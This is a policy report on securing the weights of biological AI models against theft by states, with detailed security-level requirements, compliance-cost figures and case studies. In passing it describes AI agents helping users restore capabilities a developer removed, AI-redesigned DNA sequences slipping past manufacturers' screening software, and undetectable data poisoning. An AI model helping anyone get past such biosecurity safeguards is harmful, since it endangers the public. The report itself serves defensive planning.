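Whether a model is worth protecting from a state depends on what would happen if an attempt to steal it failed. If the state could train an equivalent within a few weeks, the security would have achieved almost nothing. A state's willingness to steal a model is weak evidence that the model is worth protecting, because an intelligence service might take weights that would have cost $10,000 to reproduce just because stealing them was cheaper or quicker.

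The cost of computing could prevent a university group from training a biological AI model, but it would rarely prevent a state. If a modern graphics processor peaks at 10^15 operations per second, typically achieves 30% of that, and rents for $2.50 an hour, a training run of 10^23 operations would take about 93,000 processor-hours and cost roughly $230,000. At the same rates, a run the size of Evo 2's would cost about $5 million.

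Expertise has been a better barrier, since published code is often incomplete and training a large model takes experience. AI agents may weaken this barrier too. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, argues that frontier systems may increasingly be able to approximate some functions of restricted tools by working from scientific papers, documentation, benchmark datasets and open-source software. The brief adds that agents might help users restore capabilities that a developer had removed, or find other tools that do the same job.

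The argument is a forecast based on conversations with experts, and the brief does not report an agent rebuilding a restricted biological model. The closest evidence it cites is a RAND evaluation from June 2026, in which language-model agents could carry out the first steps of choosing and operating several biological tools. Operating a finished tool is much easier than recreating one from a paper. The Forum recommends that AI companies start testing whether their agents can replicate closed biological tools from public information. Those results would help decide which models to protect, because a model that an agent can rebuild in a week does not need state-grade security.

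Until such tests exist, officials can look at how quickly human developers have matched earlier models. They produced open models comparable to AlphaFold 3 within months. In cases like that, guarding the weights delays access to similar capabilities by perhaps half a year. The delay might be worth the expense if the model could speed up a weapons programme that was already close to success, or if defenders needed the time to prepare a countermeasure.

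The exception is a model trained on costly experimental data that nobody has published. Neither processors nor coding agents can recover measurements that exist only in one laboratory's files. A state could repeat the experiments, but stealing the model would save it from having to obtain the samples and equipment, and often from years of work. The dataset needs the same protection as the weights, since anyone who steals it can train a new model, and money spent securing the weights alone would be wasted.

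Four imaginary models show how the questions work together:

- A very large DNA model has public weights. It needs no protection, however capable it is.
- A protein-structure model has private weights, but its code and training data are public. A state could rebuild it cheaply.
- A company's enzyme-design model uses secret data but has little misuse-relevant capability. Ordinary commercial security should be enough.
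- A small model of viral variants uses several years of unpublished measurements, and only one group holds the weights. It is a strong candidate for state-grade security.

The last of these would fall below any likely computing threshold, and it may also belong to an academic group that has never needed to hire a security specialist.

### The case that the risk is overstated

All of this assumes that biological AI models can contribute seriously to harm. Peppin and colleagues (2024) were not persuaded by the available studies, which they reviewed in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They looked at whether language models could increase biological risk by giving people information and helping them plan, and whether biological tools could do so by helping people create new biological artefacts. They found that the studies of both were at an early stage, often speculative, and limited in their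 methods and transparency. They concluded that current models did not pose an immediate risk, but they did not claim that future models would be safe, and they called for better ways of studying how those models might add to the danger.

Part of the dispute is about how to treat a model that helps with only some steps of an attack. One view is that this help means little if the attacker still can't complete the other steps. Qureshi and colleagues cite Sandberg and Nelson, who argued mathematically that making several steps easier raises the overall chance of success even if the attacker must still complete every step.

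Some invented numbers help illustrate the disagreement. Suppose that an attack has seven independent steps and that an amateur has a 50% chance of completing each. The overall chance of success is 0.5^7, or about 0.8%. If a tool raises the chance to 70% for four of the steps, the overall chance rises to about 3%, nearly four times as high, but failure is still very likely. A state programme might start with a 95% chance at each step, or about 70% overall. Raising four of the steps to 99% would increase the overall chance to about 82%. The state gains much less in relative terms, but its absolute gain is about 12 percentage points, compared with about two for the amateur.

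This supports a modest form of the argument for protecting models against states, but it doesn't show that any real model has such an effect. The experiments that would settle the question are often too dangerous to perform. *Virologist Opinions*, a paper on the oversight of dual-use research, warns that relying only on theoretical potential for misuse may lead people to overestimate the risk. The Global Risk Index is open to this criticism because its assessors judged what tools might enable before anyone had tested them in depth.

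The evidence has grown since Peppin and colleagues wrote. Zakaria cites two demonstrations. In one, researchers used generative AI to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and made working versions in a laboratory. In the other, Microsoft researchers showed that AI-redesigned sequences could get past the software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders. That discovery led to better detection methods, and the Frontier Model Forum reports that upgraded software now catches some of the altered sequences.

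Both results make it harder to dismiss biological models as too weak to matter. But neither shows that a model has helped anyone cause harm, and skilled scientists with good laboratories did the work in both cases. In October 2025, the first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) still called the evidence on biological weapons "limited and contested", while noting preliminary signs that AI systems could soon help people develop them.

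The sceptics are right that the evidence can't justify securing hundreds of models. It better supports protecting a handful, each with a written reason that reviewers can reconsider. According to *From capability uplift to capability governance* (Luhachack, Connell and Berger, 2026), the US National Academies proposed an "if-then" approach to revising such decisions, in which officials watch for specified signs that AI has increased what people can do. Officials could agree in advance that if a class of models passes a certain laboratory test, developers must protect the next model of that class from the start. They could also agree on which results would remove a model from the list of protected models.

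### Selecting a model before it exists

Most proposals for testing biological models focus on testing before release. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, for example, argues that developers should evaluate the most serious risks before deployment, so that they can still add safeguards. Such tests can inform the decision to publish the weights, but they come too late to protect the weights from theft during training. Developers save copies of a model at intervals as it trains, and each copy may hold most of the finished model's capability, so moving only the final version to a secure machine leaves the earlier copies exposed.

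Selection therefore has to come before training. A group that knows early that its model will need protection can also ask for the money in its grant application, choose a suitable place to train, and warn its partners that they may not receive the weights. Carter and Butchello likewise recommend considering risk early in development, so that groups with higher-risk tools can build a hosted service into the project. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* goes further and argues for upstream reviews of risks and benefits.

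Reviewers can't test a model before it is trained, so they would have to rely on the planned data, the model's purpose, the laboratory work intended to validate it and the results of similar models. Their predictions will sometimes be wrong, so a provisional decision would be better than a permanent one. The group would train the model under protection, specialists would test the finished model, and the restrictions would end if it proved less capable than expected. Protecting a harmless model by mistake would then inconvenience the group for some months. If a dangerous model were left unprotected and its weights were stolen, nobody could retrieve them.

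Developers, funders and universities could each decide which models to protect, but each has a limitation. Developers know their models best but have an interest in a low rating. Funders have the best timing because they see proposals before training starts, but they don't see what companies build with their own money. Universities already have committees that review dual-use biological research, meaning work that could be used for good or harm. But according to *Virologist Opinions*, existing US oversight concentrates on how scientists apply a technology and does not limit its development or distribution. Manlangit and colleagues also find that the US policy is tied to particular agents, toxins and types of experiment. A committee could therefore read the rules correctly and conclude that it has no responsibility for reviewing model training.

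Government specialists know the most about weapons programmes and foreign intelligence services, but there are too few of them to read every grant proposal in computational biology. The United States also has no general system for them to work within. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, describes American governance of AI and biology as fragmented and slow, with mostly voluntary safeguards for frontier models.

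Models could be screened in stages so that government specialists review only a few. A funder could add one question to its application form about whether the project will train a model on pathogen data at Biosecurity Data Level 3 or 4, or on large unpublished datasets about pathogens. Most applicants would answer no and need no further review. A university committee could assess the rest using NTI's factors and pass the difficult cases to the government specialists, who would also judge whether a state could rebuild the model. Companies that take no public money would need a separate screening process, as would models whose developers change their plans after winning a grant.

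RAND is building a Risk Index Observatory that could help with part of this. It will turn the Global Risk Index from a one-off study into a platform that RAND updates continuously. RAND eventually plans to use automated web searches to find new tools in near real time. A specialised language model will read the tools' technical descriptions and help decide which ones human experts should review. The public will see summaries on a website, while trusted government users will have more detailed assessments.

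The public searches will find tools only after someone has described them online, when it may be too late to secure the weights. The assessments will cover both accessibility and capability, so government users should check whether they can view the two separately. RAND does not mention estimating how hard a tool would be to rebuild, and adding that would make the Observatory much more useful for deciding which tools to protect from theft.

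One part, a calculator for developers, comes closest to filling the gap before training. Developers will enter a model's characteristics and their deployment plans, and receive an estimate of its risk with suggestions for voluntary safeguards. A group could presumably do this while still planning the model. RAND says the calculator will not be a safety certificate, so a funder could use a high estimate to send a proposal for review but should not rely on a low one alone.

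## What state-grade security would demand of a research group

If reviewers decide that a planned model needs protection against a state, the research group has to change how it works before training begins. RAND lists the controls for each security level, and each level includes all the controls from the levels below. RAND offers them as benchmarks for security teams to adapt, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. Some controls suit a biology laboratory badly, while others are easier for a laboratory to meet than for a large AI company.

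| Control | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the weights | A few centrally managed places, on machines with no less secure use | Physically separate set-ups with a few defined connections | A completely isolated network, or sealed devices that do not yet exist |
| People | At most 100 with limited-output access, 50 with direct access on an isolated network, 20 able to make copies | No one person or pair can enter the secure area without further approval | Nobody works on the system alone |
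| Software and hardware | Critical updates within two to seven days; reviewed suppliers | Audited hardware; only approved applications | In-house or exceptionally trusted suppliers; formal proof that key hardware works correctly |
| Staff checks | Background checks for all; screening every six months for those with access | A reliability programme like the one for US nuclear-weapons staff | Physical protection for senior staff and people with access |
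| Building | Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every route in | Guards at all times; no phones or laptops nearby | Several armed guards; frequent inspection of every device |
| Outside testing | An elite team with staff logins and the source code | A team with a record against foreign intelligence services | As SL4, plus in-house specialists who search for unknown flaws |
| Security staff | 24 people or 5% of headcount, whichever is larger | About 100 people | No higher figure given |
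| Independent layers of defence | Two | Four | Eight |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account of SL5. It is a first draft, published in March for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The draft covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and is meant mainly for an AI company close to automating its own research.

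### Copies, access and the shared cluster

On a typical university cluster, anyone who can read a file can also copy it. To prevent this for the model's weights, SL3 would let even authorised researchers use the model only through software that runs it and returns the results, or on an isolated machine in a controlled room. RAND acknowledges that many existing workflows, including popular tools for debugging a model or studying its internal workings, break this rule because they need full access to the weights. Making another complete copy of the weights would need approval from several people, including a senior executive.

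Limiting how many people can access the model weights is the easy part for a small research group. Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted on a few dozen people at most, which others thought impossible for a large company. A ten-person laboratory already meets that limit.

The shared cluster is a much bigger problem. At SL3, a machine that stores weights cannot run less secure work or serve other organisations, but universities build clusters for many groups to share. Following Monash University's advice to AlphaFold 3 users to copy their weights onto its research cluster would break this rule. SL3 also requires critical fixes within seven days, but cluster managers often save updates for scheduled maintenance because restarting a machine can interrupt a calculation that has been running for weeks.

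At SL5, researchers would also have to change how they write code. Thiergart and colleagues place the weights in "enclaves", small isolated networks inside a larger network that has no outside connection. They prohibit interactive coding in an enclave, and every program must pass testing and be cryptographically signed before it can run there. Computational biologists often work by changing a few lines of code, looking at the result and changing them again. They could still do this elsewhere in the larger network, but not with direct access to the protected model.

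### Output limits when the model is small

Limits on outgoing data work well when a model's weights are far larger than its answers. If hardware caps how fast data can leave a machine that holds terabytes of weights, a thief might need years to extract them, even if nobody noticed. The method is much weaker for a small biological model because its weights would take less time to extract.

The weights of a protein model with 3 billion parameters occupy 6 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, or 1.5 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, the compression that RAND tells defenders to assume. One SL3 option lets each approved researcher export 1 gigabyte a month, which would be enough to move the compressed weights out in six weeks. The SL5 limit for an isolated network is 50 gigabytes a month, enough for eight uncompressed copies, though several people would have to approve any data leaving the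 network.

Limits set in proportion to the model make more sense. At SL4, RAND suggests keeping a year's total output below about 5% of the size of the weights, and it recommends treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are. For the protein model, that gives:

6 GB ÷ 10 × 5% = 30 MB a year, or about 82 KB a day

A protein of 300 amino acids takes up 300 bytes as plain text, so the whole group could take out about 270 designs a day. Its predicted structure takes up roughly 200 KB in a common text format, so one structure would use more than two days' allowance. The group could work within this limit by doing most of its analysis inside the protected system and removing only the best designs, much as Thiergart and colleagues recommend for language models. It could not run a busy public service or send collaborators predictions in bulk.

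RAND accepts that output limits may stop being workable if much smaller models become dangerous. Its experts disagreed about these limits even for large models. Some called them extremely useful, and others called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Thiergart and colleagues say that a developer needs other controls if the weights are not much larger than the outputs, but they do not say which. For a small model that only its developers use, disconnecting the machine completely is therefore safer than limiting its connection. RAND thinks that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice cannot currently defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

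### Chips, rooms and imported data

Even if the machine is disconnected, SL4 calls for an audit of all its hardware, and RAND names graphics processors and network cards as particularly large gaps. RAND also expects the security team to approve every application, and doubts that popular machine-learning software would pass a strict review because it depends on so many other packages. A laboratory could no longer install a new package whenever a student needs one.

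For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues want processors that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer or has physical access to the chip. Current commercial processors don't do this, and their makers' security plans leave out physical attacks. Developers have to ask chipmakers for these protections while a chip is still being designed. A company that buys tens of thousands of processors can do that, but a university group that buys eight will have to wait for someone else to get the protections built.

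The SL5 room resembles a government facility for classified work. Its walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous shield, it has no windows unless safety codes require them, and people enter through interlocking doors that stop anyone from following them in. Nobody may bring in a wireless device. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material is left out, or within 15 if it is locked away. University laboratories commonly share corridors, cleaners and building services with their neighbours, so few could convert an existing room without disrupting the rest of the building.

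Biological models also need outside data. Developers usually train them partly on public databases, to which laboratories around the world contribute. Thiergart and colleagues would hold all imported data in a separate staging area and screen it for material meant to corrupt a model, but they concede that nobody can yet reliably detect such material from a sophisticated attacker. An isolated group would have to accept this risk or do without new public data.

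### Vetting people who stay for a year

Personnel rules conflict with university life more than any technical control does. At SL3, everyone gets a background check. At SL4, RAND proposes some monitoring of employees, occasional integrity tests and, if possible, support from counterintelligence agencies. Thiergart and colleagues sort staff into five sensitivity levels. People at the middle level must report foreign contacts and accept limits on outside work. Those one level higher must also give notice of travel, and those at the top face restrictions after they leave.

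Staff at the top sensitivity level are screened again every 13 months, so a master's student or visiting researcher who stays for only a year would leave before the first repeat check. A doctoral student with family abroad and co-authors in four countries would have foreign contacts to report every day. The draft leaves open how to screen people who are not US citizens to an equivalent standard. That is a serious omission for biology, where nearly three in ten of the models with a known developer in Epoch AI's database involved more than one country.

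Even strict private vetting may not be enough. Thiergart and colleagues call it inherently limited because an employer can use only lawfully available private sources. A university could check a student's references and employment history, but it would have little chance of discovering that an intelligence service had recruited the student. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that developers may need government help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers.

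### How long SL5 would take

RAND gives no date for SL5, but warns that some of the work may take years. The SL5 Task Force's target is for AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding they need it. Its draft lists unsolved problems in vetting, chips and data screening.

The researchers behind RAND's scale also wrote an essay for IFP, the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, in which they say that the country would still be years from protecting its AI systems against hostile states even if national security suddenly depended on it. They want federal agencies to do several things that no developer could do alone:

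- audit the software that AI developers use;
- release protective hardware technology that the government has so far kept to itself;
- create vetting procedures for AI staff, with changes to employment law if necessary;
- build secure data centres, starting with small pilots;
- test the defences with the methods of real intelligence services.

Most of this help would reach large AI companies first, but some obstacles are smaller for biological models. According to IFP's essay, no existing facility can both defend a frontier system and make full use of it, and a frontier system may occupy an entire data centre. Thiergart and colleagues worry that their rules could prevent companies from training one model across several sites. A protein model that fits on one server has neither problem, so a research group could put some of the physical controls in place years before a language-model company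 could. The group would still have to wait for the vetting procedures and the chips.

### Ten people and a campus cluster

A hypothetical group illustrates how much an ordinary laboratory would have to change. It has a professor, two postdoctoral researchers, a software engineer, four doctoral students, a master's student and a visitor. They are using the university's cluster to train the 3-billion-parameter protein model on public sequences and three years of their own unpublished measurements.

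RAND's levels cover only weights, but the table applies the same rules to the data, which need equal protection. The table also assumes the cluster already encrypts its files and requires multifactor authentication. Without these measures, the copies on the cluster would fail at SL1 or SL2.

| Place | What is there | First level at which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory file server | Original measurements | SL3: the machine has other, less secure uses |
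| Researchers' laptops | Cleaned data and a test copy of the weights | SL2: weights may rest only on servers |
| Shared cloud folder | Data for collaborators | SL3: the provider's machines serve other customers |
| Cluster project storage | Full dataset and final weights | SL3: other groups use the same machines |
| Cluster temporary storage | 20 copies of the weights saved during training | SL3: researchers can make copies freely |
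| University backups | Older versions of the cluster files | SL3: nobody approved these copies |
| Hosted service for tracking experiments | Training records and some saved weights | SL3: an outside company can reach the weights |
| Collaborator's server abroad | Weights and part of the data | SL3: the copy is outside central control |
| Former student's portable drive | Last year's weights | SL2: weights may rest only on servers |

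The group has at least 25 copies of the weights and probably could not say where all of them are. Well-funded organisations lose track of files too. RAND cites a 2023 incident in which Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data. One forgotten copy is enough to defeat the other controls, because a thief will take the easiest route and steal the portable drive instead of attacking a well-protected cluster.

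The group could remove most of these rows by starting again on one isolated server. If it trains on 200 billion tokens, it would need about 3.6 × 10^21 operations, using the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Eight modern processors that each achieve 3 × 10^14 operations a second would finish in about 17 days. The whole project would fit in one locked room, with the data and weights on encrypted drives that never leave it. Someone would have to carry in software updates by hand, and researchers would have to go to the room to use the model.

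That change would satisfy many of SL3's rules about storage and access. The group would still lack two dozen security staff, regular screening, elite outside testers and a second independent layer of defence. The university could supply some of these, though its security team also has the rest of the campus to protect. RAND chose the figure of two dozen with AI companies in mind. It may be too high for a small system in one locked room, which gives attackers fewer ways in, but how much lower it could safely go is a matter of judgement.

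The group's failures at SL4 are harder to dispute. It would need round-the-clock guards, audited processors, a staff reliability programme, four independent layers of defence and access to about 100 security staff, or ten for every scientist. At least ten of those staff should have direct experience of state-level attackers. SL5 would add the shielded room, armed guards and chips that nobody sells yet.

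### Twenty people on commercial cloud

A start-up of 20 people begins in a better position. It can keep everything in one cloud account, give every employee a managed laptop and put security duties in their contracts. Its cloud provider's guarded data centres already meet RAND's physical requirements for SL2, and the start-up can buy most of the other SL2 measures, including round-the-clock incident response and an outside test of its defences.

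SL3 would be a much bigger step, and the recommended security team would be larger than the whole start-up. The start-up would have to move from standard cloud machines to dedicated ones on a network reserved for sensitive data. It would also have to cut off any outside service that can read the weights, and refuse to give a drug company a copy to run on its own servers unless that company's security matched the start-up's.

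RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot meet the SL4 storage rules, which call for at least a separate room for the customer's hardware, though a more specialised provider might. At SL4, the security team would also need a veto over product decisions. The company would have to vet its investors in case one used its influence to weaken security, and a founder with six months of money left might find it hard to turn an investor away.

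### Know-how in papers and people

A group could follow every rule for protecting its model's weights and still leak the know-how needed to build the model. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's scale to this know-how, which they define as the techniques and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. They consulted 20 experts and listed 44 ways it can reach an attacker.

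Weights are a file that a developer can keep in one place, but know-how is spread across code, slides, messages and memories, and a valuable idea may be short enough to explain in a few sentences. The experts rated leaks through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Leaks can also happen without spying, when an employee reveals the important detail in a conference talk or a casual conversation.

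Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation their main defence, so that few people know the complete method. This would be difficult for the ten-person group, where the student who cleans the data may also write the training code and present both at the weekly meeting. Of the five security levels that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, the lower two consist mostly of good habits, and the third adds formal classification of information. They expect the top two to bring limits on travel, remote work and communication. A doctoral student has to publish a thesis and find another job, often in another country, and will take the know-how with them.

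Developers can choose different levels for the weights and the know-how. A group might protect its weights at SL4 and its methods only at the second level for know-how, if it thinks that a thief would mainly want the weights. Whether that makes sense for a biological model depends on the source of its advantage:

- **Unpublished measurements.** A description of the training method gives a state little without the data. The group could publish the method and protect the data and weights, after checking that the paper does not reveal the measurements or explain how to repeat the experiments.
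- **A better technique that works on public data.** Once the paper is out, guarding the weights buys only a delay.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen method is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and skilled staff to apply it. These requirements are a weak defence against a capable state. Before its first preprint or conference talk, which may come well before the model is finished, the group therefore has to decide what to disclose.

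### The level each developer could reach alone

A university group working alone could probably reach SL1, and SL2 with help from a competent central IT department. With an isolated server and strong university support, it could adopt most of SL3's rules for the weights, but it would not meet SL3 in full. A start-up could reach SL2 alone, and a well-funded one with hired specialists might approach SL3. Large drug companies and national laboratories have the staff to attempt SL3 and parts of SL4. No developer can yet claim SL5.

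Leading AI companies have far larger security budgets, yet they have been cautious about promising more. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier Anthropic policy whose ASL-3 security standard was meant to protect against criminals, insiders and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard to protect against theft by states. According to IFP's essay, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. A university laboratory seems unlikely to achieve alone a level of security that these companies had not yet promised.

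The upper limits are the more certain part of these estimates. SL4 requires guards, specialists and audited hardware that a small group does not have, so any such group is very unlikely to reach it alone. It is much harder to say how well a partial defence, such as the isolated server, would work against a state. It would remove the easiest routes to the weights and might persuade an agency with other priorities to look elsewhere, but an agency that badly wanted the model could still try to recruit one of the ten people with access. The group might never find out whether its defences had held. RAND notes that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, and that many of the most serious never become public.

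## Securing each developer on its own premises: cost and compliance

The simplest regime would leave each model where its developers work and secure every site separately. Small research groups have so little experience of SL4 that there are no established figures for its cost, but two American programmes provide a starting point for an estimate. The Defense Department requires its contractors, including universities, to meet a security standard for protecting controlled unclassified information. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of biomedical research, applies the same standard to users of certain human genomic data. Both programmes require much less security than SL4, so SL4 would cost at least as much as they do.

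### 110 requirements and three levels of checking

The shared standard is Special Publication 800-171 (SP 800-171), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It has 110 requirements, such as protecting computers against malicious software. An organisation explains in a system security plan how it meets each requirement, then scores itself out of 110.

Defence contractors that handle controlled unclassified information have had to meet the standard since the end of 2017, but for years the government mostly accepted their word that they did. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the rule that created a scheme for checking compliance, explains that this failed because the Department let contractors list their unmet requirements and fix them later, and some left those lists open for years. In 2019 the Department's Inspector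 General reported that contractors did not consistently follow the standard.

CMMC has three levels:

- Level 1 has 15 basic requirements, and the organisation assesses itself every year.
- Level 2 has all 110 requirements of SP 800-171. Depending on the contract, the organisation either assesses itself or hires an accredited private assessor, in both cases every three years.
- Level 3 adds 24 requirements for "advanced persistent threats", meaning attackers with the skill and resources to try several routes, including physical entry and deception. Government staff carry out the assessment.

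The Department of Defense says that SP 800-171 alone does not sufficiently address the kind of attackers Level 3 is designed to counter. A regime that adopted Level 2 for biological models would therefore be using a standard that the department considers inadequate against capable states.

An organisation can put its sensitive work in an enclave, a separate part of the network with its own boundary, and certify only that instead of the whole network. A university could do this for one laboratory. However, the Department declined to give small firms instructions for building an enclave, saying that every organisation is different.

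### The Defense Department's estimates

The Department published separate estimates for small and larger organisations. The Level 2 figures below cover only the assessment and the first formal statement of compliance.

| CMMC level | Small organisation | Larger organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2, self-assessed | $34,277 | $43,403 |
| Level 2, outside assessor | $101,752 | $112,345 |
| Level 3, set-up | $2.7 million | $21.1 million |
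| Level 3, yearly upkeep | $490,000 | $4.12 million |
| Level 3, assessment | $9,050 | $39,021 |

The Level 2 estimates omit the cost of meeting the 110 requirements, because contractors should have met them by 2017. Most biology laboratories never had that obligation and would have to start from the beginning. The Level 3 estimates include new hardware, software and labour, but they are in addition to all the costs of Level 2.

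According to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, the head of SmartCert, a five-person company, told a congressional hearing in November 2026 that it had been quoted just under $200,000 for CMMC Level 2. The quote, about $40,000 per person, covered preparation, the outside assessor and any fixes needed to pass.

### The suspension of outside audits

CMMC began to appear in defence contracts when an acquisition rule from the Department of Defense (2025) took effect on 10 November 2025. The first phase relied mainly on self-assessment. A second phase, due a year later, would have made outside assessment a common condition of winning work. Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025) reported that the Department expected 35% of its suppliers to need an outside Level 2 assessment and only 2% to qualify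 for Level 2 self-assessment.

On 13 July 2026 the Department suspended the second phase. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports that government research had suggested the policy would drive many businesses out of defence work, and gives an estimate that compliance would cost small firms over $7 billion. *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* (Wakeman, 2026) notes that the Department kept the self-assessments. A memo of 3 September told contracting officers to remove requirements for outside assessment. The suspension and the duty to meet SP 800-171 were both still in force at the time of the November hearing.

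MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a survey of contractors in which 78% of respondents were still working towards certification or already had it. Redspin, the company behind the survey, sells these assessments, so its respondents may be keener on certification than most contractors. Only 23% of the large contractors surveyed were relaxing the requirement for their own suppliers. Drug companies that share data with a university laboratory could similarly insist on an audit that no government requires.

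SmartCert's head told the hearing that the Department's own review had found that the most promising way to reduce the burden was to mark sensitive information more clearly, so that fewer companies would have to protect anything. The equivalent for biology is to choose carefully which models need protection before spending money on securing them.

When a small firm can't afford to comply, the Department's position is that the firm should not receive the sensitive information. The government can't withhold a biological model in the same way, because the developer creates it. A developer that couldn't afford to comply would have to abandon the model, move the work elsewhere or, unless something prevented it, publish the weights, which would leave nothing to protect.

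### The same standard in genetics laboratories

The NIH rule is a closer match because it applies to computational biologists. Since 25 January 2025, researchers who want controlled-access human genomic data have had to attest that any institutional system they use to read or store the data meets SP 800-171, according to *Summary of Recent Updates to the NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2025) by COGR, an association of American research universities. The University of Virginia told its researchers that the change affected 20 databases.

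COGR explains that the rule also covers people who use the data to build tools and platforms. A group that trains a model on these data should therefore already have a compliant system for them, and could keep the weights there too.

NIH made the change easier to absorb by giving six months' notice and applying the standard only to new or renewed agreements, so laboratories did not all have to comply on the same day. Researchers who rent a commercial cloud service must provide an attestation for that service too, according to the University of Maryland, Baltimore.

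Universities turned the rule into conditions for their staff. The University of Washington's *NIH Controlled-Access Genomic Data Security Requirements* (2024) required research teams to comply by the time the university accepts an NIH award involving such data. Washington University in St Louis tells researchers to keep the data in an environment that meets the standard's 110 controls.

There appears to be no public total for what this cost. COGR lists implementation cost among universities' difficulties with cybersecurity rules. It also notes that CMMC Level 2 is based on the same standard, so the defence figures are a fair guide to what one isolated group would pay. The average cost to a genetics laboratory was probably lower, because NIH doesn't require an outside assessor and a university can build one compliant environment for many laboratories.

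The attestation is also the rule's main weakness, because NIH receives a promise that a system is secure. The Defense Department had already found this arrangement unreliable.

### When institutions assess themselves

Georgia Tech's dispute with the government shows what can go wrong. In 2022 two former senior members of the university's cybersecurity compliance team sued it under the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf over false claims and keep a share of any money recovered. The government later took over the case.

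The university's Astrolavos Lab allegedly failed to take basic precautions, such as installing, updating or running antivirus tools, while it did sensitive cyber-defence research for the Defense Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Tech, Justice Department Finalize Fraud Settlement* (2025). The Health Care Compliance Association's *GA Tech ‘Worked Hard to Educate’ DOJ* (2025) reports that the two former employees also claimed the university had fabricated the security scores it submitted.

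Georgia Tech's research corporation agreed in September 2025 to pay $875,000 to settle a federal lawsuit over alleged cybersecurity violations. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Tech settles federal lawsuit after alleged cybersecurity violations* (2025) reports that the university denied the allegations and did not admit liability. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true. Pennsylvania State University had earlier settled a defence cybersecurity case for $1.25 million, according to the Health Care Compliance Association.

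The laboratory studied cyber-defence, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation. The Record reports that the Justice Department quoted a 2019 email in which the laboratory's head called an antivirus program "a nonstarter". If a specialist in computer security objected to antivirus software, a biologist may well object to a rule that stops students from installing their own programs.

Companies have had similar trouble. In November 2026 the defence contractor ILC Dover and a related company agreed to pay $13 million to settle False Claims Act allegations. The alleged failures included inaccurate assessments and, for long periods between 2018 and 2024, missing security plans, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026). The government did not allege that anyone had broken in.

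The Inspector General's findings are better evidence that such failures were widespread, because a few settlements can't show how common they are. The Georgia Tech case is more useful for showing how the government learns of a failure, because people whose job was to check compliance made the complaint. A ten-person biology group has no compliance staff to notice a false score and report it.

The penalties may also be too small to change behaviour. Georgia Tech's settlement was less than a third of the $2.7 million the Department expects a small organisation to spend to set up Level 3. If a group thought it had a 10% chance of a similar penalty, the expected cost would be $87,500, well below SmartCert's quote for Level 2. Legal fees, bad publicity and possible triple damages would add to that, but a careless group might still decide that compliance was not worth the money.

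Outside audits are cheap by comparison. For a small organisation at Level 2, an outside assessment costs about $67,000 more than a self-assessment and is valid for three years, so the extra cost is roughly $22,000 a year. Finding assessors would not require a new industry either. By 2024 the Defense Department's own assessment centre had examined 357 organisations, more than even a very broad biological regime would need to cover.

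Audits make it more likely that a group has the required controls, but they don't show that those controls would stop a state. An outside assessor would probably notice missing antivirus software but might miss a foreign intelligence service already inside the network, and would normally not return for three years.

### The cost of 5, 50 or 300 developers

These figures are enough for a rough estimate of what a regime would cost over five years:

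five-year cost = number of developers × (set-up cost + 5 × yearly cost)

Five developers is the upper limit that the Global Risk Index suggests for leading published tools. Fifty allows for undisclosed company models, guarded models that the Index may have scored too low, and new projects. Three hundred is roughly how many developers a regime might have to cover if it included all those with private weights, regardless of capability.

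The estimate rests on these assumptions:

- Each developer has one site and counts as a small organisation.
- Level 2 costs $200,000 to set up, in line with SmartCert's quote.
- Level 2 costs $120,000 a year to maintain. About $35,000 of this pays for the next outside assessment and the yearly statements of compliance. The rest pays for half the time of one IT specialist, at the Department's rate of $86 an hour.
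- Level 3 costs $2.9 million to set up, which is the Level 2 cost plus the Department's $2.7 million and a small amount for the assessment.
- Level 3 costs $610,000 a year, which is the Level 2 cost plus the Department's $490,000 and a few thousand dollars towards the next assessment.
- Prices stay the same for five years.

| Developers | Level 2: set-up | Level 2: yearly | Level 2: five years | Level 3: set-up | Level 3: yearly | Level 3: five years |
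|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.2 million | $0.12 million | $0.8 million | $2.9 million | $0.61 million | $6 million |
| 5 | $1 million | $0.6 million | $4 million | $15 million | $3 million | $30 million |
| 50 | $10 million | $6 million | $40 million | $145 million | $31 million | $300 million |
| 300 | $60 million | $36 million | $240 million | $870 million | $180 million | $1.8 billion |

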